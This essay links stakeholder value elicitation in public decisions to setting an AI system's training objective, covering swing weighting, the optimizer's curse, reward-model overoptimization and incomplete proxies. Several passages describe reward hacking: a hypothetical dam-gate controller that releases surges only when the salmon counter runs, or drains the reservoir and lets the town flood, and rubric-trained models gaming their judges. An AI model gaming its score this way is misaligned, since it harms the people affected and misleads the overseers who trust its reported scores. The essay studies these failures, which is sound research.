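# What stakeholder value elicitation in public decisions teaches about setting a shared AI system's objective

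## How a stakeholder value model is built, and what an AI system's objective is

Stakeholder value elicitation is a way of preparing a public decision when the people it affects want different things. An analyst works with each group to find out what its members care about and records the answers as scales, scores and weights. These form the group's value model, which scores every option open to the authority. Since the 1970s, analysts have done this for dam plans, energy policies and waste sites. *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) sets out the theory and is one of the founding texts of the field. Some researchers now want to use a similar method to set the objective of an AI system that serves many people.

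The arithmetic is no harder than a weighted average of school marks, but it is harder to say what the numbers mean. A probability can be based on counting, because half of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 50% happen. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, points out that value has no such basis, because it comes from preferences, and a preference by itself gives only a ranking. To turn rankings into numbers, the analyst relies on people's sense of how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Nobody else can observe that strength in a person's choices, so the analyst has to ask about it, and most of the method consists of careful ways of asking.

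### An imaginary river

Suppose a river authority is considering four plans. Plan A is a high dam run for electricity. Plan B leaves the river without a dam. Plan C is a lower dam with a fish ladder. Plan D is a dam whose reservoir is kept half empty to take in flood water. Two groups care about the outcome. Power users want cheap electricity, and anglers want salmon.

The analyst starts by listing objectives. Morton suggests asking what would separate a good choice from a bad one. This can take time, since people are often unsure of their own objectives, even in decisions that matter a great deal to them. The list should cover everything the groups care about, count nothing twice, and omit anything that is the same across the alternatives. Both groups may care about the town's drinking water, for example, but if none of the four plans affects it, the analyst leaves it out. The remaining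 objectives for this river are more power, more fish, and fewer floods.

Each objective then needs an attribute, a scale that measures how well a plan meets it. Power can be measured in gigawatt-hours a year, fish by the number of salmon reaching the spawning grounds each year, and flood safety by the number of homes flooded per decade, where fewer is better. Where no natural unit exists, analysts construct a scale, such as a star rating with a description for each star. They also set a range for each attribute from its worst level to its best, here taken from the four plans. Power is lowest under B and highest under A, salmon are fewest under A and most numerous under B, and flooding is worst under B and rarest under D.

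Filling in the table takes both subject-matter experts and stakeholders, according to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a British government introduction to such methods with some emphasis on public-sector decisions. The experts estimate how each plan would perform, and the stakeholders judge how much that performance is worth to them. For example, a hydrologist can estimate how many homes would flood, but she has no special authority on how bad that would be.

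Scoring converts performance on each attribute into a value from 0 for the worst level to 100 for the best, and the scores in between express strength of preference. Plan C scores 70 for power, so moving from B's output to C's is worth 70% as much as moving from B's to A's. Equal increases in gigawatt-hours need not add equal value. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, raising the capacity of a crisis response service from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

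The analyst can trace such a curve by repeatedly dividing the value scale in half. The analyst first asks a person which number of salmon makes the gain from the worst level to that number exactly as welcome as the gain from that number to the best level. That number scores 50, and asking the same question about each half gives the numbers that score 25 and 75. The method is attractive because people only have to say when two gains feel equal. When analysts ask for numerical ratings directly, the same person tends to give different answers on different days.

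A point of power and a point of fish are not yet worth the same amount, so each needs a weight. The standard way to find the weights is swing weighting. The analyst describes a river at the worst end of all three ranges, with B's power output, A's salmon and B's floods. The analyst then asks which one the group would raise from its worst level to its best if it could raise only one, and which it would raise next. Each of these changes from worst to best is a swing. Power users pick power, then flood safety, then fish. Asked how much each swing matters, they answer that the flood swing is worth half as much as the power swing, and the fish swing a sixth as much. With the power swing set at 1, the three values are 1, 1/2 and 1/6, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.6 for power, 0.3 for flood safety and 0.1 for fish. The anglers give the same answers with fish and power swapped,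 so their weights are 0.1 for power, 0.3 for flood safety and 0.6 for fish.

These questions are about specific changes between stated levels, not the importance of fish in general, so each weight applies only to the range of levels used to set it. The British government's guidance on public spending, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls swing weighting the critical element in making trade-offs.

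Analysts can check the answers by deriving the weights a second way. In Morton's example of buying a house, the buyer's most valued swing is a fall in price from £220,000 to £120,000, and an increase in size from 500 to 700 square feet is worth half as much. The analyst then offers a choice between a small house at £120,000 and a large one at £220,000, and raises the price of the small one until the buyer has no preference between them. Suppose that happens at £180,000, which scores 50 points on this buyer's value curve for cost. The whole size swing is then worth 50 points of cost, so size again gets half the weight of cost. If the two methods had given different weights, the analyst would have gone back to the buyer with both answers.

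The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights from comparisons of two criteria at a time. People judge how much more important one criterion is than the other on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. A calculation on the whole table of judgements then produces weights that add up to 1. Unless the analyst modifies the method, the comparisons do not refer to the worst and best levels of each criterion.

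With scores and weights in hand, the analyst adds up:

$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(a)$$

Here $v_i(a)$ is the score of alternative $a$ on attribute $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that attribute. For the power users, plan A comes to

$$V(A)=0.6\times100+0.1\times0+0.3\times40=60+0+12=72.$$

To keep the example simple, both groups accept the same 0–100 scores and differ only in their weights. Real groups may also disagree about the curves.

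| Plan | Power | Fish | Flood safety | Power users' total | Anglers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: high dam | 100 | 0 | 40 | 72 | 22 |
| B: no dam | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| C: lower dam, fish ladder | 70 | 60 | 50 | 63 | 58 |
| D: half-empty reservoir | 40 | 30 | 100 | 57 | 52 |

Power users rank the plans A, C, D, B, and anglers rank them B, C, D, A. The analyst can show the authority both rankings or average the groups into one. Either way, only the gaps between totals are meaningful, because a 0 marks the worst level in the range, not an absence of value. For power users, A's lead over C (9 points) is 1.5 times C's lead over D (6 points). But the anglers' totals don't show that B is nearly three times as good as A.

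Nobody knows their own weights to the second decimal, so the last step is to vary them and see what changes. If flood safety stays at 0.3 and weight moves from power to fish, plan A remains the power users' first choice until the weight on power falls from 0.6 to 0.5, where C ties with A. If the weight on flood safety rises instead and the other two shrink in proportion, it has to go from 0.3 to 0.44 before D ties with A. The power users' choice is therefore fairly insensitive to the exact weights, but the anglers' choice is much less secure. B leads C by two points, and moving 0.02 of weight from fish to power is enough to put C ahead, so an angler who gives fish a weight of "roughly 0.6" hasn't been precise enough to choose between them.

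Morton considers an analysis unfinished if it stops at the ranking, and says there is no right answer to find when objectives conflict. The purpose is to help people explore the problem and reach a considered decision. British policy is stricter. According to the Government Analysis Function, when public money is at stake, departments may use the method only to narrow a long list of options, and must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

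### When adding is legitimate

Adding up weighted scores assumes mutual preferential independence, which means that how much of one thing a person would give up to gain some of another does not depend on how much there is of anything else. Under this assumption, an angler who would accept a certain loss of power in return for ten fewer flooded homes would accept the same loss whether salmon are plentiful or scarce.

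The formula needs this condition because any term that two plans share cancels when they are compared. If two plans leave the same number of salmon, both totals contain the same fish term, so the same plan scores higher whatever that number is. If an angler's preference between the two plans flips when the salmon disappear, no choice of scores and weights will reproduce it. Conversely, with three or more attributes and given some technical conditions, an additive formula can always represent preferences that pass this test. With only two attributes there is no third to vary, so the theory needs a different test. Morton explains one called the Reidemeister condition, under which ties between three suitably placed pairs of options imply a tie between a fourth pair.

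The condition is about preferences, but it is easy to mistake for a claim about facts. On the river, high power output tends to come with few salmon because dams block them. This correlation doesn't undermine adding the values together. It would be a problem if how much an angler valued flood protection depended on the size of the salmon run.

Analysts listen for the words "it depends". If a stakeholder will not judge one attribute before hearing about another, their preferences for the two may not be independent. The Government Analysis Function advises revising the list of objectives before trying a more complicated formula. Morton describes a house buyer who would like both a park and a swimming pool nearby, but who cares much less about the pool once there is a park. She wants somewhere to exercise, and replacing the two criteria with that one removes the problem. Separate salmon counts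 for two branches of a river might also need to be replaced with a single criterion, if a healthy run in either branch would satisfy the anglers.

Some interactions remain however the attributes are grouped. Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the years by a factor for the quality of life in them. They cannot add points for length to points for quality, because an extension of zero length is worth nothing however good the health in it would have been. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) gives the example of wealth and air, where the money needed to make up for losing some air depends on how much air is left. This example is mostly evidence against the simplest additive model, in which every unit of an attribute counts the same. An additive model with a curved score for air can reflect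 its growing scarcity, but no curve can express the fact that money is useless to someone with no air.

The additive model also does not account for risk, because it is built from questions about sure outcomes. One dam design might be certain to score 50 for flood safety, while another has an even chance of scoring 0 or 100. The average is the same, yet a town could reasonably prefer the first. Abbas distinguishes a value function, which ranks sure outcomes, from a utility function, which the analyst derives from people's choices between gambles. Only a utility function justifies ranking alternatives by their expected score. An analyst who already has a value function can convert it by asking about gambles over the total value $V$ and drawing another curve through the answers.

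### What an AI system's objective is

An AI system's objective here means the standard by which training scores the system's behaviour. Training favours behaviour that scores well and produces a policy, a rule that determines what the system does in every situation. A high score in training does not guarantee that the system will behave as its designers hoped. But the designers choose the objective, so that is where they could include stakeholders' values. They have three main ways to supply the objective.

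A **hand-written reward function** is a formula that returns a number after each action. A system trained on it by reinforcement learning acts, receives the numbers, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the expected future total. This total is $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, stress how much the result depends on the reward. If the reward omits or misstates something, the learned behaviour may be far from what anyone wanted. A programmer could train a controller for a dam's gates this way, with a daily reward for power, fish and flood safety.

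A **reward model** takes over where nobody can write the formula, as with a helpful answer to a letter of complaint. People see two outputs and pick the better one. Designers then train a network $r$ to score the outputs so that the scores predict the picks, commonly by setting the probability that people prefer output $x$ to output $y$ at

$$P(x\succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}.$$

Once the scores fit the recorded choices, they serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. As in the river example, only differences in score matter, since adding a constant to every $r$ changes nothing. But here people judge whole outputs, and nobody states a weight. Any trade-off the judges made between candour and tact, for example, is blended across all of them in the network's parameters, and no one can read it directly as they can read the 0.6 in the power users' model.

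A **written specification** is a document in ordinary language about how the system should behave. Examples include Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. A text does not produce a training signal by itself, so developers need a way to turn it into one. In one common method, a language model reads pairs of answers alongside the document and judges which complies better, and these judgements are used in place of human comparisons. Developers can also train the system directly on example answers that follow the document. Specifications usually state priorities in words and leave the exact trade-offs to the person or model applying them. Developers often combine these forms in one system.

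Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a formula similar to the river one. It keeps a separate reward for each objective and combines them afterwards, most simply as a weighted sum with fixed weights. Vamplew and colleagues cite language models that Zeqiu Wu and colleagues tuned on such sums, with separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness. They also warn that a weighted sum may not capture the intended behaviour, and that researchers therefore often use a curved combination, which has to apply to the totals accumulated over time and not to each step's reward. Applying the curve before adding up the steps can give a different result from applying it after. For example, no salmon one year and 10,000 the next make the same total as 5,000 in both years. If the value of salmon flattens out as numbers grow, scoring each year separately favours the even pair, while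 scoring the two-year total treats the pairs alike. River planners decide which to use when they choose the attribute, but someone writing a reward can make that choice by accident.

Using an elicited value model as a reward raises the question of risk again. Reinforcement learning maximises an expected total, which is an average weighted by probability, but swing weighting asked people only about sure outcomes. A gate controller trained on the power users' scores would treat an even chance of the best or the worst flood record as equal to a certain score of 50. The power users might agree with that, but nobody asked them. According to Abbas, the designer would need to ask the further questions about gambles before using the scores as a reward.

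A system is shared when one objective governs its behaviour towards many people whose value models differ. Vamplew and colleagues count as stakeholders both the users and anyone else the system's decisions affect. The gate controller has to be shared, because the river has one water level for anglers and power users alike. A chatbot can adapt its manner to each user, but a rule about which requests to refuse applies to everyone and also affects people who never use the chatbot. For a system to take all its stakeholders into account, Vamplew and colleagues say, its rewards must cover every aspect of the problem that any stakeholder considers relevant, and the choice of policy must reflect all their interests. If the designers do not know how to combine the objectives, they can train a set of policies suited to different weights and leave the choice among them until the system is in use. If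 they fix the combination in advance, they can train for the single policy that is best under it.

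## Choosing among a few options and searching an open set of policies

The river authority is choosing among four plans, but a computer that controls the gates of the finished dam has many more policies to choose from. Suppose it can set the gates to any of ten openings each morning and distinguishes a hundred states of the river by water level, season and weather forecast. A policy assigns one opening to each state, so there are $10^{100}$ policies, and nobody will describe more than a few of them. Training the computer means searching this set for a policy with a high score. The authority could use the same value model to choose a plan and to train the computer, but the two tasks differ in ways that affect how good the model has to be.

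| | Authority choosing a plan | AI system trained on a fixed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the options | Engineers and stakeholders, before anyone scores them | The training process, as it goes along |
| How many there are | Four | More than anyone could list |
| Who forecasts the consequences | Specialists, for every plan | Usually nobody; the system acts and receives a score |
| How often the model is used | Once | At every training step, and the resulting policy then acts in every new case |
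| Who can reject the answer | The authority, before it builds anything | Developers, after testing a sample of the behaviour |

The lack of a forecast in training probably matters most. Before the authority scores plan D, a hydrologist predicts how a half-empty reservoir would affect the river, and she can object if the plan looks good for a bad reason. A gate policy found in training could release a surge of water on the days when the salmon counter runs and hold water back on all other days. An engineer who proposed this policy would have to defend it to anglers. In training, it gets a high fish score without anyone having to defend it, and that score makes the behaviour more likely.

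Developers can still reject an AI system by retraining it or declining to release it. But they have to infer what its policy will do in most situations from the ones they tested, whereas a public authority can read the forecast for the top-scoring plan and reject it for another.

### A model just good enough for one decision

Analysts reasonably accept fairly rough value models, because a model's form and content only need to be sufficient to solve a particular problem. Phillips calls such a model requisite in *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984). The people who own the problem build the model with a decision analyst. If its results make them uneasy, they look for the reason and develop the model further. They also vary the inputs, as in the weight tests on the river, and can stop when no new intuitions arise.

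The power users could stop refining their weights quite early, because they prefer plan A whether their weight on power is 0.6 or 0.65. The anglers need to refine theirs further because they rate plans B and C almost equally.

Whether a model is requisite therefore depends on the options. Suppose someone proposes a fifth plan that scores 95 for power, 30 for fish and 40 for flood safety. The power users' total for it is 72, the same as for plan A, so the second decimal of the weight can now decide which plan ranks higher. An open search can turn up many close rivals like this one. The designers don't know these options when they set the objective, so they can't stop refining the model once it is good enough for a known list.

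AI developers follow a version of this procedure when they train a system, watch what it does, feel uneasy about some of it and change the reward. The stopping rule can fail, because developers may stop when nothing they have seen so far bothers them, and further training or an unfamiliar situation may then produce behaviour they would have objected to. Phillips expects a decision model to be more adequate when the people building it hold varied views and challenge one another. That should help with an AI objective too, but people can only challenge behaviour that somebody has shown them or thought of.

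### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even a value model with no systematic error becomes misleading when people use it to pick a winner. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the problem its name. Suppose option $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$, and the analyst's estimate is $V_i=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. Whatever the errors turn out to be, $w$'s estimate is at least as high as $b$'s, so

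$$E[V_w]\;\ge\;E[V_b]\;=\;\mu_b\;\ge\;E[\mu_w].$$

The last step holds because no option is truly better than $b$. On average, the winner's estimate is therefore at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if the errors can make the wrong option win. This requires only that the estimates be unbiased, so the errors do not have to be normal or independent.

The size of the overestimate does depend on such details. In the simplest case, $n$ options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The option with the most favorable error then wins, and the expected overestimate is $\sigma m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. When $\sigma$ is 5 points, the expected overestimate is about 5 points for 4 options, 16 for 1,000 and 24 for a million. It grows slowly because $m_n$ never exceeds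 $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

The winning option's expected overestimate is close to its largest when the options are equally good. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, for three options with evenly spaced true values, it is 0.85 standard deviations when there is no gap, 0.54 when the gap is one standard deviation and 0.21 when it is two. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than first reported. If the totals in the river table were the true values and each estimate had an independent error of 5 points, the power users' winner would be overestimated by about 1.4 points on average. For the anglers, whose top plans are closer together, the overestimate would be about 3.3 points, which is more than B's lead over C.

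It also matters whether the errors in the estimates are independent. If the hydrologist overestimates the salmon by the same amount for every plan, no plan gains an advantage and the choice adds no further bias. Similar policies tend to share errors like this, so choosing among a million gate policies that differ only in what they do on one morning in June is more like choosing among a handful of options than among a million.

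Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected of such an option before the analysis. If true values vary normally around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate after seeing $V$ is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m).$$

Suppose river plans typically score 40, give or take 10, and estimates of their scores are typically off by 5. An estimate of 90 then shrinks to 80. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them lowers the score expected from the top plan but doesn't change the ranking. It can change which plan is chosen when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, a familiar design's estimate of 60, with an error of 2 points, shrinks to about 59, while an untested scheme's estimate of 64, with an error of 10 points, shrinks to 52, so the familiar design now ranks higher.

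The correction is only as good as the prior. One reader complains in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, that it is not obvious which prior to use. Someone evaluating a dam can at least look at other dams, but when no one has run a kind of policy before, the designer has to guess both how good such policies usually are and how wrong the value model is about them.

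Repeated selection makes the problem worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that keep a proposed change when it measures better than the current version. A change that really lowers the score by 5 points, measured with an error of 5 points, passes this test about one time in six. When it passes, the average error is about 7.6 points, so a loss of 5 looks like a gain of 2.6. An automated loop can build each new version on the last mistake, whereas a river authority makes this kind of mistake at most once.

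Under the normal assumptions above, a wider search increases the overestimate but still finds a much better plan. The plan with the highest estimate among four would have an average estimate of about 51 and an average true value of about 49. Among a million plans, those averages would be 94 and about 83. More searching would lead to a worse plan only if the errors were of another kind.

### What happens when training pushes on a score

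In AI training, more searching sometimes makes things worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, optimised a language model against one of the small models, and checked how the large one scored the results.

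In one version they generated $n$ answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest. They measured how far this moved the language model from its starting behaviour by a distance $d$, the square root of a standard statistical measure of divergence, which grows with $n$. The large model's score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score rises to a peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, and by this formula the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The team chose the formula on data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning also produced a rise and a fall, with a slightly different formula. Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, as Gao and colleagues point out, because it would make the true score rise whenever the measured one does.

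One explanation is that a search reaches options for which the score was never accurate. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and badly wrong on strange ones, and optimisation makes strange answers more common. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a deliberately simple example, in which an analyst fits a straight line to past treatments and recommends the treatment at the far end of the line. The model is accurate and calibrated on the data, but there are few data at that end, and the actual benefit is zero. Checking the model on held-out data does not help, because those data are sparse in the same place. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that the outcome of training depends on the reward's accuracy among the very best responses, not on its average accuracy. Elicited value models can have the same problem, because analysts ask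 about the levels that the listed plans would reach, and an optimised policy may end up well outside them.

More judgements help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidate answers for each. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

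$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed. On this law, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Searching further than $\log M$ allows adds nothing to the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. The measured peaks fitted the square root of the logarithm very well. For the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

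Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to choosing among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons, which is close to the setting of the optimiser's curse. Their theorem applies to pairwise comparisons and does not directly cover swing weights, which carry more information per answer. Still, a few dozen answers from each group probably could not support an unlimited search.

Scoring rubrics are a closer match for a stakeholder value model. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as "mentions the side effects". A language model judges whether an answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is the additive formula from the river, with every score either 0 or 100. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, using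 a weaker judge for training and three stronger models as a reference panel. At each check, they looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit. The share of these criteria that the whole panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a much better training judge, the shares stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb.

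Problems remained even with the better judge. After medical training with it, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. The judge had applied the rubric fairly well, and the problem was mostly what the rubric left out.

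Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked such a run in *Rubric Dropout*. Every 20 training steps, they tested a model with 8 billion parameters on questions from a separate benchmark and had both the training judge and a stronger judge mark the answers. On the medical questions, both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

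These experiments use AI judges in place of people, so they don't prove that the answers became worse for patients or students. The two rubric papers also aren't fully independent, since both come largely from Scale AI and use the same cheap judge. But Yang and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that the stronger judge is merely stricter. A constant difference in strictness would shift one curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors change as the model changes could cause that divergence, so they also examined the answers and found that they had become more uniform and template-like.

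Some of the remedies resemble Smith and Winkler's. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's reward before choosing the highest-scoring answer. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) varies how much training relies on the rubric score. An independent judge's score was 0.317, compared with 0.271 under ordinary training, though the rubric score was slightly lower. Yang and colleagues instead leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single criterion is always worth exploiting. With 30% or 50% of the criteria left out, the science score finished near 53% instead of 46%, though this was still 16 to 18 points below its peak.

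None of this helps much with an error that nobody suspects. A penalty for uncertainty works where the designers know that the score is unreliable, but the medical rubric was wrong about things it did not mention. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to bring about a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would have been safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable outcomes. How often real environments meet those conditions is a separate question, but the pattern of good outcomes at moderate capability and bad ones at high capability is at least consistent with the curves from training.

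### When people search widely and machines choose from a menu

The two jobs differ in degree. Engineers often search very large sets of designs, and some build stakeholders' preferences into the search. In *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (Özer and Wolfert, 2026), the computer combines these preferences and then maximises the result over every feasible design, with no shortlist. A dam's height alone can take infinitely many values, so the number of options cannot separate the authority's job from the gate controller's.

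These examples are much simpler and safer than a policy search, however. Each has two measures of performance and at most two people with preferences. Forecasts for two dams that differ in height by half a metre will have nearly the same errors, which limits how much a search can gain by finding designs whose errors happen to favour them. The search also produces a design on paper, which engineers can examine before construction begins. Public bodies come closer to the controller's situation when they apply one value model to case after case, as with the score that ranks patients for donated lungs in the United States.

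Some AI systems also choose from short menus. A chatbot that drafts four answers and sends the highest-scoring one has as many options as the river authority, but no specialist has studied them. A set of policies trained for different weights is also a menu. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that stakeholders choose from it by consultation or a vote, but warn that this takes time and has the known problems of voting. Choosing this way would restore people's power to reject an answer. But each policy on the menu was itself found by searching for high scores, so its scores are likely to overstate how good it is. The people choosing would need to see how each policy behaves, preferably in situations not used in its training.

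## Choosing the attributes: ends, means and what is left out

Training on medical rubrics made answers worse mainly in ways the rubrics did not mention. A stakeholder value model has the same weakness because its formula has no term for anything its attributes do not measure.

### Ends and means

Decision analysts separate ends objectives, which people care about for their own sake, from means objectives, which they care about because of what those lead to. The usual test is to keep asking why something matters until the person has no further reason to give. For example, a townsman wants plenty of empty space in the reservoir because it can then take in a flood, which will keep his house dry. He has no further reason for wanting a dry house, so that is an ends objective, and the empty space is a means to it.

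When choosing among a few plans, scoring the means instead of the end may do no harm. If the dams that keep more space empty also let fewer homes flood, both measures rank them the same. Training can make the two measures diverge. A gate controller rewarded for the average amount of empty space over the year could drain the reservoir in the dry months and fill it in the wet ones, when there is plenty of water to generate electricity for sale. The reservoir would still be half empty on average, but the town would flood. A controller rewarded for keeping homes dry would gain nothing by doing this.

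Ends are often harder to measure than means, so analysts don't always use them. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) distinguishes natural, constructed and proxy attributes. Homes flooded per decade is a natural attribute, because it counts the thing itself in a unit everybody reads the same way. A star rating is a constructed attribute. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines a proxy attribute as an indirect measure of an ultimate objective. Empty reservoir space is clearly a proxy for flood safety, but the salmon count is harder to classify. It measures the end directly for an angler who wants to see many fish come back. For an angler who wants the run to sustain itself, it is only a proxy, since salmon can reach the spawning grounds and fail to breed there.

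Keeney and Gregory say attributes should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable, and that people usually give the choice too little thought. These properties can conflict. The number of flooded homes is a direct measure, but serious floods are so rare that decades of records may include only a few. Anyone can log the water level every morning, but it is an indirect measure. An authority that scores four plans once can pay a hydrologist to estimate how many homes rare floods would reach. Training an AI system requires a score for every trial, perhaps millions of them, so developers are under much more pressure to choose attributes that are easy to record.

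### How the length of the list affects the weights

The way an analyst divides up an objective should not affect its total weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested this by asking subjects to weight attributes in value trees, which are diagrams where broad objectives branch into specific attributes. Every tree had three objectives, but the number of attributes specifying them varied from three to six. Subjects gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree that were specified in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that derive weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues think that detail makes an objective more noticeable and easier to recall.

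In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), dividing an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it, and could also change the order in which people ranked the attributes. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that people start by giving every item an equal share, then adjust towards what they really think but stop too soon. This explanation can be put into numbers.

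Suppose the power users' real weights are 0.6 for power, 0.3 for flood safety and 0.1 for fish, but they start from equal weights and move only three quarters of the way to their real ones. Each stated weight is then three quarters of the real one plus a quarter of an equal share. With three attributes, fish get a weight of about 0.16, and plan A, the high dam, still beats plan C, the lower dam with a fish ladder, by 66 points to 62. Suppose the analyst then replaces the fish attribute with three, for spring salmon, autumn salmon and trout, and each plan scores the same on all three as it did on fish. An equal share falls from a third to a fifth, the three fish attributes together get about 0.23, and plan C beats plan A by 62 to 61, even though what the power users care about has not changed. On this model, the analyst could avoid this reversal by asking for weights on the three broad objectives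 first and then dividing the fish weight among its parts.

Someone who writes a scoring rubric for an AI system can make this mistake without consulting anybody. Eight lines about what a medical answer should cover and one line about its length may each have a weight that looks sensible on its own, yet coverage ends up with most of the reward. The splitting experiments used people and value trees, so they don't show how large the effect is in rubrics, but its consequences are easy to predict. At worst, the river authority would build plan C, which engineers had examined, whereas training would keep adding material to the answers for as long as the extra coverage lines added more reward than the excess length took away.

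### What happens to an attribute that nobody included

People also leave out objectives. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies in which participants omitted nearly half of the objectives that were relevant to them. An analyst can reduce these omissions by interviewing several groups, showing people lists that others have drawn up, and asking what could make a plan go badly. Some omissions are deliberate, however, and are good practice when the alternatives are known.

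Water temperature is an example. Suppose engineers screen the four river plans and find that the water stays cool enough for salmon eggs under all of them. The analyst then rightly drops temperature, as with the town's drinking water. Once the dam is built, the authority trains a gate controller on the three remaining attributes. The controller learns to hold water back through late summer and autumn and release it in winter, when electricity is expensive, because this earns more. The river below the dam runs low and warm. Salmon still reach the spawning grounds, so the count holds up, but many of the eggs die. The count will fall several years later, when that generation fails to return. If each training trial covers a single year, that fall never lowers the controller's score.

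Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how bad it can get when an objective leaves out attributes. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1,\dots,s_L$, and her utility $U(s)$ rises with every one of them. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits which combinations are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so giving up some of one makes room for more of another. Each attribute has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot go. A machine gradually changes the world to raise a proxy utility $\tilde U$, which rises with $J<L$ of the attributes and does not depend on the others.

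If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute it ignores will be at its worst possible value. To prove this, suppose the machine ignores river temperature and has settled while the river is still cooler than the warmest it could get. The machine could then let the river warm slightly, use the water this saved to generate more power, and get a higher score, so it had not settled.

That need not be a disaster, because the floor might be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is one. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person below that level if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. This is true of every incomplete proxy exactly when, for every $u$, the set of possible states that give her at least utility $u$ is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it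 either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are a common reason for that, since each extra unit of power is worth less while the losses elsewhere grow.

The theorem covers every continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, so eliciting the weights more carefully doesn't help. Even if the power users stated their trade-off between power and floods perfectly, the eggs could still be lost.

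Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that ranks posts for a website. The designer values advertising income, meaningful engagement, variety and the community's well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose that income and engagement start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system's objective includes only income and engagement. If the system takes equally from the other two, the total value rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5, so the incomplete objective can look successful for quite a while. The total then falls. If no amount can go below zero, income and engagement end at about 7.1 each, variety and well-being at zero, and the total at 14.1.

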